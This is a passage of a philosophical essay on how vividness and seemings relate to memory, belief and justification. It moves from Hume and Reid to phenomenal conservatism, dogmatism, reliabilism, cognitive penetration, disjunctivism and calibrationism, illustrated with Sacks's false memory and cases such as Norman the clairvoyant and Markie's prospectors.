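If we defined ideas as copies and impressions as originals, vividness would no longer determine which was which. A feverish woman might see a lion beside her bed. Her mind has assembled the lion from colours and shapes she has seen before, so it is an idea even if it looks as solid as the bedpost. We could then say that her mistake is taking an idea for an impression.

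If "idea" meant "copy", Hume's copy principle would be true by definition. But he reached the principle by surveying impressions and ideas and finding that they come in pairs, so he had to be able to tell them apart beforehand. He also plainly meant it as a discovery, because he admits an exception. Hume thinks that if a man had seen every shade of blue but one, and someone laid out the other shades in order, he would notice the gap and could picture the missing shade. He would then have a simple idea that wasn't copied from any impression, which this definition would make impossible.

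The definition would not help the feverish woman either. She would have to compare her lion with the impressions it came from to discover that it is a copy, and those impressions are gone. The Stoics were in a similar position on Frede's reading, because a causal fact determines which kind of impression a person has, whether or not she can tell.

Even an original impression need not be grounded. In *Of the impressions of the senses and memory*, Hume says we can never be certain whether sensory impressions come from an object, from the mind's creative power, or from God. If the mind could create an original impression of a lion, it would still be an impression in Hume's sense, but it would be fabricated, since it would seem to come from an animal that was not there. An accurate memory is a copy, but it is grounded in the event it came from. So even someone who could perfectly sort her impressions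 from her ideas would still have to find out which of her ideas were memories.

### Faded memories and liars

Dauer (1999) notes in *Force and Vivacity in the Treatise and the Enquiry* that Hume also uses force and vivacity to distinguish memories from other ideas, and beliefs from fictions. Early in the *Treatise*, Hume gives two marks of memory. A remembered idea keeps much of the vivacity of the original experience and lies somewhere between an impression and a pure idea, while an imagined one loses that vivacity entirely. Memory also keeps the order of the original experience. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, someone who remembers a tune has ideas of the notes in the order she heard them, but she can imagine the same notes in any order.

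When Hume returns to memory later in the *Treatise*, he gives up order as a test because, he says, nobody can call back a past impression and compare its arrangement with that of a present idea. The simple parts of ideas don't help either, because memory and imagination draw on the same stock of them. He concludes by elimination that only superior vivacity distinguishes memory from imagination. In doing so, he assumes that something in an idea must show whether it is a memory. Arcesilaus would have questioned that assumption and concluded that nothing in an idea shows whether it is a memory.

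Daniel Flage, in *Hume on Memory and Causation*, thinks that people in practice use vivacity to tell a memory from something they have imagined, while the preserved order reveals what a memory is. On his reading, a memory consists of a mental image and a description, roughly "the experience that originally caused this image and closely resembles it". A description can pick out something nobody can now inspect, just as "whoever wrote this letter" can pick out a stranger. If we apply this to Sacks, his image of the burning bomb came with such a description, but no experience fitted it, because he had never seen the fire. Flage's account identifies the error more precisely than vivacity does, and it resembles Bernecker's causal theory. But Sacks could not have used it to find the error, because he could examine only the image.

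Hume's own examples show vivacity misleading people about memory in both directions. A painter who wants to portray an emotion tries to observe someone feeling it, because a recent memory is livelier than anything he could invent. After a long time that memory fades, and people say they think they remember something but are not sure. Liars make the opposite mistake when they repeat a story so often that they come to believe and remember it, because repetition has given the fiction as much force as a real memory.

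A person whose memory has faded knows she is unsure and can look for other evidence, but a liar who has convinced himself feels no doubt that would prompt him to check. Vivacity also decays, so it is a poor guide for comparing ideas of different ages. A daydream from this morning may well be livelier than an accurate memory from thirty years ago.

In a passage he added in 1740, Hume describes two men who shared an experience that one of them has forgotten. His friend reminds him of the time, the place, the company and what everyone said and did, but the forgetful man regards it all as fiction. Then his friend mentions a detail that brings everything back. The man has the same ideas as before, but they feel different, and he now believes them.

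Hume takes this to show that a memory can differ from something imagined only in how it feels. The case also shows how someone could acquire a false memory. The friend had supplied all the details before the feeling changed, and Hume's example of the liars shows that repetition can change the feeling even when the event never happened. If repetition had caused the change here, the forgetful man would have noticed no difference, just as Sacks noticed none.

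### Belief as a lively idea

Hume originally defined a belief as a lively idea connected with a present impression. *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief* (Jacovides, 2024) sets out Hume's main argument. Whether a person believes that something happened or merely thinks of it, the object of her thought is the same. Hume assumed that changing anything about an idea except its vivacity would make it an idea of something else, just as changing anything about a shade of colour except its brightness would make it a different shade. Since belief doesn't change the object, it can add only vivacity to the idea.

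Hume also says that this vivacity comes from present impressions, which pass some of their liveliness to the ideas that the mind associates with them. In Boehm's example, if you see someone throw an apple into the air, you believe that it will fall, but if you only imagine the throw, you form no such belief. Past experience is also necessary. Hume says that a newly created Adam, with perfect powers of reasoning but no experience, could not have predicted what such an object would do. In ordinary cases, the liveliness of a belief comes from what a person perceives now and what she remembers of similar cases, which gives her some reason to expect that lively ideas will often be true.

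However, ideas can become lively in other ways. Children absorb opinions through repetition, and astonishment makes a quack's story feel convincing. Hume also says that pilgrims who have seen the Red Sea and Jerusalem believe more firmly in the miracles supposed to have happened there. Their accurate memory of a place makes an event they never saw more vivid. Something similar may have happened to Sacks. He knew the ground behind his family's house, and by Hume's principles his memories of it could have enlivened the scene he had read about.

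Thomas Reid, one of Hume's earliest critics, thought Hume's definition of belief absurd. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he imagines three people thinking about life after death. One firmly believes in it, so by Hume's definition his idea of it is lively. Another is undecided, so his idea is faint. The third firmly believes there is none. If his idea is faint, a firm belief can go with a faint idea, and if it is lively, Hume's definition implies that he believes the same thing as the first man.

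Hume could reply that to disbelieve something is to have a lively idea of an alternative. For example, someone who denies that Caesar died in his bed has a lively idea of Caesar's murder. This reply works less well for someone who denies an afterlife, because it is hard to say what they would picture.

Reid also denied that sensing, remembering and imagining differ only in degree. In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he describes a man who strikes his head hard against a wall, which gives him an impression. Reid says that by Hume's definitions, a gentler blow should then be a memory, and barely touching the wall should be imagination. The joke is slightly unfair, because Hume thought that ideas are copies, and a light touch is a fresh sensation. But to make this reply, Hume would have to admit that copying matters as well as strength.

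Reid held that perception, memory and imagination are different kinds of mental act. Even if he is right, vivacity could still help a person tell them apart, just as we can often tell gold from brass by weight although the two metals differ in kind. His objections therefore count much more against vivacity as a definition than against vivacity as evidence.

### Poetry against madness

Hume himself found a counterexample in madness, which he discussed together with poetry because both make fictions unusually lively. In a passage that Boehm quotes, he says that a disturbance of the blood and spirits can leave a madman with "no means of distinguishing betwixt truth and falshood". The madman's wildest fancies are as vivid as his reasoned conclusions, and sometimes as vivid as sensations. The passage goes further than the opening of the *Treatise* and anticipates the exception in the *Enquiry*.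 In 1739, Hume treated poetry as a milder form of the same thing. A poet caught up in composing has a "counterfeit belief" in what he describes, but the least reflection dispels it.

In the 1739 version, Hume says that poetic ideas are always fainter than beliefs. He replaced that paragraph in the Appendix he published the following year, where he says that a poem may present its subject in livelier colours than a history does, even though we believe the history and not the poem. Jacovides compares imagining Dracula biting Lucy with believing that Dover is the capital of Delaware. The vampire scene is much more vivid, but we believe only the fact about Delaware.

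If a fiction can be more vivid than a belief, belief cannot simply be vividness. Hume withdrew the premise that ideas of the same object can differ only in vivacity, and wrote that it would have been nearer the truth to say that they differ in feeling. He tried several names for the feeling of belief, including force, solidity, firmness and steadiness, but admitted that none was quite right, and in the *Enquiry* he says that its proper name is belief.

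Jacovides concludes that Hume ended up with two kinds of vivacity, which Jacovides calls phenomenological and doxastic. Phenomenological vivacity is the brightness of the mental picture, and doxastic vivacity is the feeling of taking something to be real. Other scholars dispute this reading. Emily Kress notes that Hume's official definition of belief mentions only one kind of vivacity. Jacovides replies that this is true of the 1739 definition, but that she overlooks Hume's admission of error. Dauer thinks the admission should have destroyed Hume's account of how vivacity passes from impressions to beliefs. Jacovides suggests in reply that the feeling of belief could spread from one idea to another in the same way. The retraction is plain in the text, so Jacovides is probably right that Hume changed his mind, though Hume presented the change as a minor correction.

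The change makes belief easier to define but makes the feeling that marks it less useful as evidence. A person can notice how vivid a mental picture is before she decides whether to believe it. But if she notices that an idea has the feeling of belief, she has only learned that she already believes it, and giving that as her reason would be circular. She could still ask how often her past convictions turned out to be right, but to answer she would need a record separate from the feeling.

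### Whether a person in a fever could use it

Poetry deceives few people for long because it makes a picture more vivid without producing belief, whereas a fever or a fit of madness can make it vivid and also make people believe it. Boehm gives the example of Macbeth, who hallucinates a dagger that seems present and real and affects how he thinks and feels. If force and vivacity alone made something real for the mind, Hume would have to count the dagger as real for Macbeth.

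In reply, Boehm argues that Hume applies the word "reality" to the members of a system that the mind forms from its memories and present impressions. A new perception has to fit with this system. Hume also says that reflection on general rules keeps us from believing an idea more strongly every time it becomes more vivid. He compares this to how we correct for distance, so that an object twenty feet away seems as large as one of the same size ten feet away. Once his fit has passed, Macbeth can reflect that the dagger has gone, that solid objects do not appear and vanish, and that he was in a violent state of mind. He can then conclude that his own condition made the dagger vivid. Boehm grants that someone who was permanently and completely mad could never do this.

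This resembles Descartes's test for dreams, and the correction again comes afterwards. But Hume's rule also requires a person to ask what made an idea vivid, which she can sometimes do at the time. Suppose that when she is well, 90% of her impressions and 2% of her ideas are strikingly vivid. Vividness then multiplies the odds that a perception is an impression by 45. If a fever makes 80% of her ideas equally vivid, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.1, and she should almost ignore it. To make this adjustment, she has to know that she has a fever, which she can't learn from the vividness of what she sees but might learn from a thermometer or a nurse. She also has to be able to reason about the fever's effect, and Hume says that madness disorders all the powers of the mind.

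Hume's rule also affects what justifies a belief. Boehm argues that, for Hume, a belief about the unobserved gets its authority from having vivacity that comes from experience. The amount of vivacity is not decisive, since he says that the imagination often produces more of it than experience does. A dull expectation based on many past cases can therefore have more support than a thrilling story about a miracle. But the belief's justification then depends on where its vivacity came from, and people are often wrong about that. A man who absorbed an opinion in childhood may find it impossible to doubt and suppose that he learned it from experience. Comparing it with his other beliefs may not help, because he may have absorbed many of them in the same way. As Boehm acknowledges, Hume does not explain how the mind judges whether its perceptions fit together.

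### Whether vividness is one thing

Hume treated vivacity as a single scale until he had to divide it to account for poetry, and commentators still disagree about what the scale measures. Trudy Govier and Stephen Everson think it measures a perception's effects on the rest of the mind. Dauer objects that Hume took force and vivacity to be something we are aware of, and that this reading makes impressions hard to distinguish from beliefs. A man who is certain that his house is on fire may run as fast as one who sees the flames. Wayne Waxman identifies vivacity with a felt sense of reality, but Dauer thinks a similar difficulty remains, since a firm belief can feel as real as a sensation. Boehm prefers a "sense of presentness", which also has a strong effect on the mind. On any of these readings, vivacity would not protect the feverish woman from error, because her lion could frighten her,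 feel real and seem to be present in the room.

Amy Kind, in *Imaginative Vividness* (2017), doubts that any single property fits what philosophers mean when they call one imagining more vivid than another. Two obvious candidates, brightness and detail, can vary independently. A person may have a dim but detailed image of a street and a bright image of a plain red square, and which is more vivid depends on whether brightness or detail counts. If Kind is right, Hume's statement that feverish ideas approach impressions is incomplete until someone says in what respect they do so. They might match impressions in brightness but be less detailed or less steady.

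Jorge Morales defends the opposite position in *Mental Strength* (2023). He argues that every conscious experience has a degree of mental strength, and that the intensity of a pain, the vividness of an image and the strikingness of something seen are all degrees of this one quantity. There is some independent support for a common scale, since people can fairly consistently adjust the loudness of a tone until it seems to match the brightness of a light. Morales could also accept much of what Kind says, because people may ordinarily use "vividness" to cover detail and clarity as well as strength.

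If there is such a quantity, researchers could test Hume's claim about impressions and ideas by measuring how much the strengths of the two overlap. But the strength of a perception would depend on what the object was, as well as on whether there was one. A nightmare is a stronger experience than a quiet knock at the door, so a person who judged by strength alone would trust the nightmare more.

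## Whether seeming true justifies belief

Hume admitted that a fever or a poem can make a fiction as vivid as a fact, and few philosophers now hope to find an experience that could never mislead. Many instead defend the weaker claim that when something seems true to a person, she has some reason to believe it, though other evidence may outweigh that reason. On this view, someone who seems to remember locking the front door has some reason to think she locked it, even though people can seem to remember things they only imagined.

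A seeming is the state in which something strikes a person as true, before she decides whether to believe it. It need not be vivid; most people find it obvious, without picturing anything, that nothing can be blue all over and red all over at once. A seeming is also different from a belief, because a straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. A person can therefore cite a seeming as a reason for her belief without the circularity in Hume's later view.

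### Phenomenal conservatism and dogmatism

The philosopher Michael Huemer introduced the term "phenomenal conservatism" in 2001 for a general principle about seemings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, which he wrote, gives a version that amounts to this:

If something seems true to a person, and she has no reason to think it false or to distrust how it seems, then its seeming true gives her at least some justification for believing it.

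Here p is any claim, and a defeater is a reason for doubt. The principle covers perception, memory, introspection and intuitions about abstract matters. Under it, a seeming provides only some justification, which may be too little to act on, and the principle does not imply that seemings are usually accurate. Huemer regards trusting them as a rational default. By his principle, Sacks had some justification for believing that he had watched the thermite bomb burn, until his brother told him otherwise.

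A similar principle about beliefs would be much less plausible. Richard Foley imagined someone whose evidence falls just short of justifying a belief, but who adopts it anyway. If merely believing something gave a person a reason to believe it, the new belief would make up the shortfall and so justify itself. A second look could also make up the shortfall, but that isn't odd, because the look is separate from the belief it supports.

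In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, Pryor (2000) defends a principle he calls dogmatism, which applies only to perception. On this principle, when it perceptually seems to a person that p, she thereby has justification for believing p that does not rest on her justification for believing anything else. Pryor calls such justification immediate. A driver who sees the fuel gauge at "E" and concludes that she is out of petrol also relies on what she knows about gauges, so her justification is not immediate. If she sees a light ahead, she needs no such background knowledge to be justified in believing it is there. Pryor restricts his principle to what experience represents directly, and admits it is hard to say exactly what that includes.

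Pryor argues against a sceptic who thinks a person needs an independent reason to believe that no demon is deceiving her before she can trust her eyes. He grants that all her experiences could be false, and that she probably can't rule out the demon without relying on her senses. But he denies that she has to rule it out first. He also argues that a person can have a justified belief without being able to defend it, just as a small child can have a good character without being able to argue for it. He believes that perception would justify beliefs no matter how unreliable it was, though he doesn't try to prove this.

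### Defeaters

Huemer distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, if a stick looks bent in water but feels straight, the way it feels is evidence that it isn't bent. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the seeming is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. For example, someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on a red-looking wall loses her reason for thinking the wall is red, though it may still be red.

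Sacks acquired both kinds of defeater. Michael's correction rebutted his belief that he had seen the fire, and David's letter undercut the memory by explaining how Sacks could picture the fire so clearly without having seen it. But defeaters protect only people who have them, and while Sacks was writing his memoir, he had no grounds for doubt. Phenomenal conservatism gave him no reason to look for any.

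Pryor counts only ordinary evidence as a defeater. The bare possibility of a demon is not enough, but a ticker tape across your visual field with the message that you are a brain in a vat would be. He defers a more troublesome case, in which you learn that you are a brain in a vat on seven mornings out of ten. Nothing about this morning's experience is suspicious, but you have learned that the base rate of grounded experiences is low.

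Defeaters raise a further difficulty for Huemer because he holds that they too must be based on seemings, as *Huemer's Self-Defeat Argument* (2010) notes. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, so each seeming is evidence against the other. *The problem of mutual defeat in Strong Phenomenal Conservatism* argues that the two defeat each other, and that comparing their strength or number does not solve the problem. In practice, people trust their hands because they know that water bends light. That knowledge rests on other seemings, so people settle the conflict by how well each seeming fits with the rest, as in Carneades's account.

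### The self-defeat argument

Huemer's most controversial argument is that anyone who rejects his principle undermines her own position. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Every belief that is a serious candidate for being justified rests on seemings.
2. A belief is justified only if what it rests on is a source of justification.
3. So if seemings are not a source of justification, no belief is justified, including the belief that seemings are not a source of justification.

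The first premise allows for beliefs that rest on something other than how things seem, such as a belief in life after death that someone holds only because she wants it to be true. Huemer thinks such beliefs are not plausible candidates for justification. Earl Conee objected that people often accept an argument's conclusion even though the conclusion does not seem true in itself, as with the answer to a long calculation. Huemer can reply that the starting points of the calculation seemed true.

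*Defeating the self-defeat argument for phenomenal conservativism* suggests other ways to reject the first premise. One possible alternative to seemings is acquaintance, a direct awareness of something that can occur only if the thing exists, as the Stoics claimed of the cognitive impression. A person who hallucinates a pink rat can't be acquainted with it, because there is no rat, but she may still think she is.

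Laurence BonJour raised a simpler objection: even if the argument is sound, it shows only that some seemings justify beliefs, whereas Huemer's principle covers every seeming without a defeater. Someone could consistently hold that a seeming justifies belief only when it comes from a reliable source, or only under certain background conditions. The argument works well against someone who distrusts all seemings, but it doesn't help us decide whether Sacks's memory of the fire was one that justified belief.

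### Reliabilism and the deceived believer

Reliabilists think that whether a belief is justified depends on how often the process that formed it leads to the truth. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable mental process produced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he left the required share of true beliefs vague, but it has to be well above half. Ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. If the process starts from other beliefs, those have to be justified too. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable.

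Sosa's *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* lists three problems for reliabilism, beginning with the generality problem. We can describe the process that produces any belief more broadly or more narrowly. Sacks formed his belief about the fire by remembering, which is usually reliable. He also formed it by recalling a scene from childhood, which is probably less reliable, and by recalling a scene that someone had described to him in a letter, which is a very poor way to learn what one witnessed. A reliabilist has to say which description counts, because that determines whether Sacks's belief was justified.

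Sosa's second problem is the new evil demon problem, which Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer raised in the early 1980s. Imagine someone who has had exactly your experiences, apparent memories and intuitions since birth, and who reasons as carefully as you do. A demon has produced all her experiences, and no physical object she seems to see exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument against reliabilism:

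1. The deceived person is no less justified in her beliefs than you are in yours.
2. The processes that produce her beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

Phenomenal conservatism easily explains the first premise, since the same things seem true to you and the victim, and neither of you has defeaters. But it also implies that justification has no necessary connection with accuracy. All the victim's perceptual seemings are fabricated, and with no grounded ones to compare them with, nobody could measure how well they distinguish grounded from fabricated content.

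Some reliabilists reject the first premise and say that the victim is blameless but not justified. Similarly, a person who takes a stranger's coat from a rack because it looks identical to her own has done something impermissible, but her ignorance excuses her.

Goldman later tried a compromise in which beliefs from reliable processes are strongly justified and blameless beliefs from unreliable processes are weakly justified. BonJour objected that this doesn't capture the original judgment that the victim is just as justified as we are. Robert Audi added that she seems better placed than someone brainwashed into the same belief, even though both are blameless and neither used a reliable process. Audi's comparison is harder for Goldman to answer, because it suggests that the victim has something in her favour besides being blameless.

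### Norman the clairvoyant

BonJour had already objected to reliabilism in 1980, arguing that a belief can come from a reliable process and still be unjustified. In his example, Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day the power leads him to find himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York City. He has no image of the President and no experience resembling perception. BonJour thinks Norman's belief is not justified.

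Unlike the demon's victim, Norman has an excellent source, but as far as he can tell, his belief is no better than a hunch. If BonJour is right, a source's reliability does not justify a belief when the person has no idea that the source is reliable. Phenomenal conservatism also implies that Norman's belief is unjustified in BonJour's version of the case, because Norman has the belief without a seeming. But if we add that it seems true to Norman that the President is in New York, the principle implies that he has some justification. People who thought he was guessing before may doubt that this feeling makes much difference.

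Goldman replied that people judge Norman as they do because they keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable and unreliable, and clairvoyance resembles processes on the unreliable list, such as telepathy. This may explain the judgment, but it doesn't show whether the judgment is correct. Jack Lyons instead added a requirement that the belief come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as vision did. He thinks readers picture Norman's power as something he acquired recently, for example after an encounter with radioactive waste.

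*Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) finds several of the reliabilist replies unsuccessful, both for Norman and for a similar character, Mr Truetemp. Mr Truetemp gets accurate beliefs about the temperature from a device in his head that he doesn't know is there. The article proposes that a special kind of defeater, concerning the source of the belief, removes the justification that reliability would otherwise provide.

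People with blindsight who have hunches about things they report not seeing start in a position similar to Norman's. If experimenters tell them how often their hunches have been right, they have a reason to trust the next one. Norman could get the same kind of reason by writing down his hunches and checking them against the newspapers. Most philosophers on either side would probably then agree that he was justified.

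### The prospector's wish

Peter Markie's case, which McGrath (2013) quotes in full in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration*, depends on how a seeming came about. Two people are panning for gold. One has learned to recognise gold nuggets by sight, and the other has not but badly wants to find one. A pebble that really is gold appears in the pan, and it seems to both of them to be gold, to the expert because of her training and to the novice because of his desire.

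Both prospectors see a real pebble and correctly believe it is gold, so neither truth nor the presence of an object explains the difference between them. The novice's own mind supplied the idea that the pebble is gold, just as Heracles saw real children but took them for his enemy's. The content of the novice's belief is therefore partly fabricated and true by luck. Phenomenal conservatism appears to imply that he has the same kind of justification as the expert, but Markie thinks wishing cannot provide it.

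One reply is that the novice has a defeater, since he presumably knows that he has never learned to recognise gold. This answers the case as most people would imagine it, but not if he wrongly and understandably thinks he has learned. Pryor, a dogmatist, could instead say that the novice's experience directly represents only a shiny yellow lump. Pryor allows that training can change what people's experiences represent, so the expert might literally see the pebble as gold. But he would then have to explain why a strong desire could not have the same effect.

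Pryor also suggests, in a note, that perception justifies belief because of a "phenomenal force" that makes it feel as if we can tell that something is true just by having the experience. Elijah Chudnoff made this idea more precise. In his view, an experience justifies believing a claim if it makes the claim seem true and makes the person seem to be aware of something that makes it true. When you see a hand in front of you, for example, you seem to be aware of the hand itself. John Bengson similarly argues that perceptions and intuitions, unlike mere inclinations to believe, present the world as being a certain way.

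This requirement helps with another of Markie's examples, in which a brain malfunction suddenly makes it seem to someone that the walnut tree he sees was planted on 24 April 1914. Nothing he seems to see makes that date correct. The novice may be in the same position if he sees the yellow colour and merely feels sure that the pebble is gold. But the expert also sees only the surface, so the requirement may exclude her too, unless her training lets her seem to see what makes the pebble gold. The requirement also does not exclude a complete hallucination or a memory like Sacks's, in which he seemed to be watching the fire itself.

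McGrath thinks Markie's case refutes the general principle, even when we restrict it to perception. He proposes that seemings justify beliefs only when they are receptive, meaning that the mind did not reach them by something like an inference from its other states. A seeming that develops out of a wish, or out of another seeming, would then need a good basis, as a conclusion does. This explains what is wrong with the novice's belief, but he may have no way of knowing that his seeming is not receptive.

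### Jill's fear and Jack's face

In *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, Siegel (2011) gives the example of Jill, who believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, her belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. She takes how he looks as further evidence and becomes more confident that he is angry. Philosophers call this kind of influence of beliefs, moods or desires on experience cognitive penetration.

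Siegel compares this to gossip. Jill tells Jack something, he forgets where he heard it, and when he repeats it to her she counts him as a second source. In both cases, Jill thinks she is checking her belief against the world when she is checking it against itself. Siegel does not object to every influence of this kind. A radiologist's training may make an X-ray look different to her, and she learns more from it than a novice would.

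Suppose that Jack is angry at one in five of his meetings with Jill, and that he looks angry to an ordinary observer 90% of the time when he is angry and 10% of the time when he is not. An ordinary observer who sees an angry face should raise the probability that he is angry from 20% to about 69%. If Jill's fear makes him look angry to her 90% of the time whether or not he is angry, her experience should leave the probability at 20%. But it may seem to her just like the experience that would justify an ordinary observer in being 69% confident.

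Defenders of phenomenal conservatism accept that Jill's experience is a bad guide but still say it justifies her belief. Matthew Skene suggests that critics are judging Jill, who is irrational, when they should be judging her belief, which is reasonable given how Jack looks to her. Chris Tucker says that Jill is justified but blameworthy, and that she lacks something else that knowledge requires. Huemer compares her to someone who hallucinates because of something she did earlier but doesn't know she caused it.

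A decade earlier, Pryor had pointed out that sunglasses affect what people see, but nobody thinks the sunglasses help justify beliefs about what they see. Background beliefs could affect experience in the same way. So an outside influence on experience need not affect justification. In Jill's case, however, the belief that alters her experience is the same belief that the experience then supports.

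Siegel later argued in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), which she summarises in *1. An epistemic puzzle*, that an experience can itself be irrational if it comes from an irrational fear or belief. Chudnoff's *Experience and Epistemic Structure* explains how this differs from defeat. A defeater takes away support that an experience would otherwise provide, whereas on Siegel's account Jill's experience provides less support from the start, even if she has noticed nothing wrong.

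Rival theories may not escape the problem. Tucker argues this in *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too*, using a character called Wishful Willy, whose desire for gold makes a yellow object look like a nugget. McGrath makes a similar point about theories on which experience justifies belief only together with background trust in the senses. The novice prospector's belief looks no better however much of this trust he has. Reliabilists can say that wishful seeing is usually unreliable, but it would be reliable in a stream where nearly every yellow pebble was gold, even though the novice's desire would still be shaping what he saw.

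### Seeing, seeming to see and knowing which

All these cases rest on the assumption that seeing something and only seeming to see it provide the same evidence if the experiences are indistinguishable. John McDowell rejected this assumption in 1982. On his view, called disjunctivism, someone who seems to see a hand either sees that there is a hand or merely seems to. If she sees the hand, her reason for believing it is there is that she sees it, which she could not do if it were not there. The demon's victim has only the weaker reason that she seems to see a hand.

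In *A Dilemma for Dogmatism*, Haddock makes the related objection to Pryor that a person cannot intelligibly offer "it seems to me that p" as her justification for believing p. If that is all she can say, what she says would be just as true if p were false. Pryor can reply that she does not offer the seeming as a premise, and that having the experience is enough.

According to disjunctivism, Sacks had better evidence for the unexploded bomb, which he remembered, than for the fire, which he only seemed to remember. But he could not tell which memory was which. McDowell would answer that a person's mistakes in the bad case do not show that she lacks knowledge in the good one. The Stoics could say the same about dreaming and waking. This is a fair answer to someone who denies that we ever know what we see, but it does not help a person tell which of her own memories are real.

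In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished being certain from knowing. He was responding to G. E. Moore, who had held up his hands and claimed to know that they were there. To be certain is to have no doubt, but a person can be certain and wrong, in which case she has to say that she only thought she knew. So her certainty, however strong, can't establish that something is true. When someone has checked a sum and says that the answer is right, he doesn't infer this from his feeling of certainty.

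Wittgenstein also thought that some certainties are not conclusions from evidence. Anyone who checks whether a letter is genuine takes for granted that the world existed before last week. He compared such assumptions to the hinges on which a door turns. If a friend suddenly imagined that he had lived for years in a town he had never visited, Wittgenstein would call this a mental disturbance rather than a mistake, which can happen within ordinary inquiry. The friend might be as certain as anyone is about where they live.

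Wittgenstein denied that the difference between knowing and believing is a difference between mental states. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), argues that knowing is a mental state, though people cannot always tell whether they are in it. He also holds that a person's evidence is what she knows, so the victim of a deceiving demon has less evidence than we do.

This would be an awkward result if people could always tell how things seem to them, because seemings would then be a safer foundation than knowledge. Williamson argues that they cannot. He imagines someone who feels freezing at dawn and warms up so slowly that he is hot by noon, and who considers throughout whether he feels cold. Divide the morning into milliseconds. The argument then uses two assumptions:

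1. If he feels cold at one moment, he knows at that moment that he feels cold.
2. If he knows at one moment that he feels cold, he still feels cold a millisecond later.

Williamson defends the second assumption on the grounds that the man's confidence hardly changes in a millisecond. If he stopped feeling cold a millisecond later, he would still be almost as confident that he felt cold, and he would be wrong. His confidence a moment earlier would therefore not have been reliable enough for knowledge. But together the two assumptions imply that if he feels cold at dawn, he still feels cold at noon, when he is hot. Williamson rejects the first assumption and concludes that at some moment the man feels cold without knowing it. The same reasoning applies to any state that comes or goes gradually, including something's seeming true.

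Selim Berker has objected that the second assumption could fail if feeling cold depends closely enough on whether the man would judge that he does. Even if Williamson is right, the failures of self-knowledge he identifies occur at borderline moments, and Sacks was never in doubt about how the fire seemed to him. The argument shows that seemings are not completely transparent, but people can usually still tell when something seems true to them.

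### Background trust and expected reliability

Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, asks why having a certain feeling should suggest that a belief is true. He answers that perception justifies belief partly because we have justified background beliefs that perceptual experiences indicate the truth. BonJour also thinks that a person with no reason to trust her seemings would have to regard reaching the truth as an accident. Huemer replies that requiring such a reason leads to a regress, because she would then need a reason to trust that reason, and so on.

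Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, explores a position that avoids the regress. He suggests that people may be entitled to accept the assumptions behind perception without evidence for them. This resembles Wittgenstein's remarks about hinges, though Wright calls the entitlement rational, while Wittgenstein was less inclined to call such certainties justified.

Roger White offered a probabilistic reason for thinking that background trust has to come first. Let E be the fact that it looks to you as if there is a hand in front of you, and let F be the hypothesis that the thing in front of you is a fake that looks exactly like a hand. Since F guarantees E, Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives:

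P(F | E) = P(F) / P(E) ≥ P(F)

So looking cannot make the fake less likely. If the thing is a hand, it is not a fake, so your confidence that it is a hand can be at most 1 − P(F | E), and therefore at most 1 − P(F). You can be 95% confident that it is a hand after looking only if you were at least 95% confident beforehand that there was no such fake.

*In defence of dogmatism* replies that White wrongly treats having an experience and believing that one is having it as equally able to justify beliefs. Pryor's principle concerns only the experience. This reply may save the claim that a person can be justified without reflecting. But someone who does reflect and wants consistent probabilities must still start with some confidence that her experience is not fake.

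White (2009) examined calibrationism, a rule for setting that confidence. Under this rule, people treat their own judgments like thermometer readings. When a person concludes that p, her confidence in p should match how reliable she would have expected to be on that sort of question beforehand. If she would have expected to be right 80% of the time, she should be 80% confident, however certain she feels. The rule sets confidence before the results are known, unlike calibration as a measure, which compares confidence with results afterwards.

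White's rule can justify favouring a conclusion reached by bad reasoning. Suppose two tired doctors each have to choose between a dose of 10 mg and one of 15 mg, and the patient's records support 10 mg. One doctor chooses 10 mg on that basis, but the other misreads the records and chooses 15 mg. Both know that doctors this tired get such questions right 60% of the time. By White's rule, each should be 60% confident in her own answer, so the second doctor would be right to favour 15 mg even though the records count against it.

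Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz (2015) changed the rule to prevent this. In their version, a person's confidence in the answer her evidence actually favours should match her expected reliability. Both doctors should then be 60% confident in 10 mg. The second doctor cannot knowingly follow this rule, because she thinks the records favour 15 mg. Sliwa and Horowitz could reply that a standard for good reasoning need not be usable by every bad reasoner.

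Calibrationism handles the prospector's case well if he knows his track record. If only one in fifty of the pebbles that look like gold to him is gold, he should be 2% confident that the next such pebble is gold, however much it glitters. The rule is less helpful to someone who has no track record and no idea how reliable to expect herself to be. Huemer holds that she should trust her seemings by default, while White's argument implies that any confidence she reaches depends on what she assumed at the start.

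### Disagreements about justification and about truth

The facts of the invented cases are stipulated, so nobody can dispute them. The verdicts below are those of phenomenal conservatism and Goldman's original reliabilism when the person has no defeaters.

| Case | What the case stipulates | Phenomenal conservatism | Goldman's original reliabilism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demon's victim | Her beliefs about her surroundings are false | Some justification | Not justified |
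| Norman | His belief is true and its source reliable, but nothing seems true to him | No justification from a seeming | Justified |
| The novice prospector | His belief is true, but a wish produced the seeming | Some justification | Not justified, if such wishes usually mislead |
| Jill | Jack is not angry, and her belief made his face look angry | Some justification | Not justified, if such looks usually mislead |

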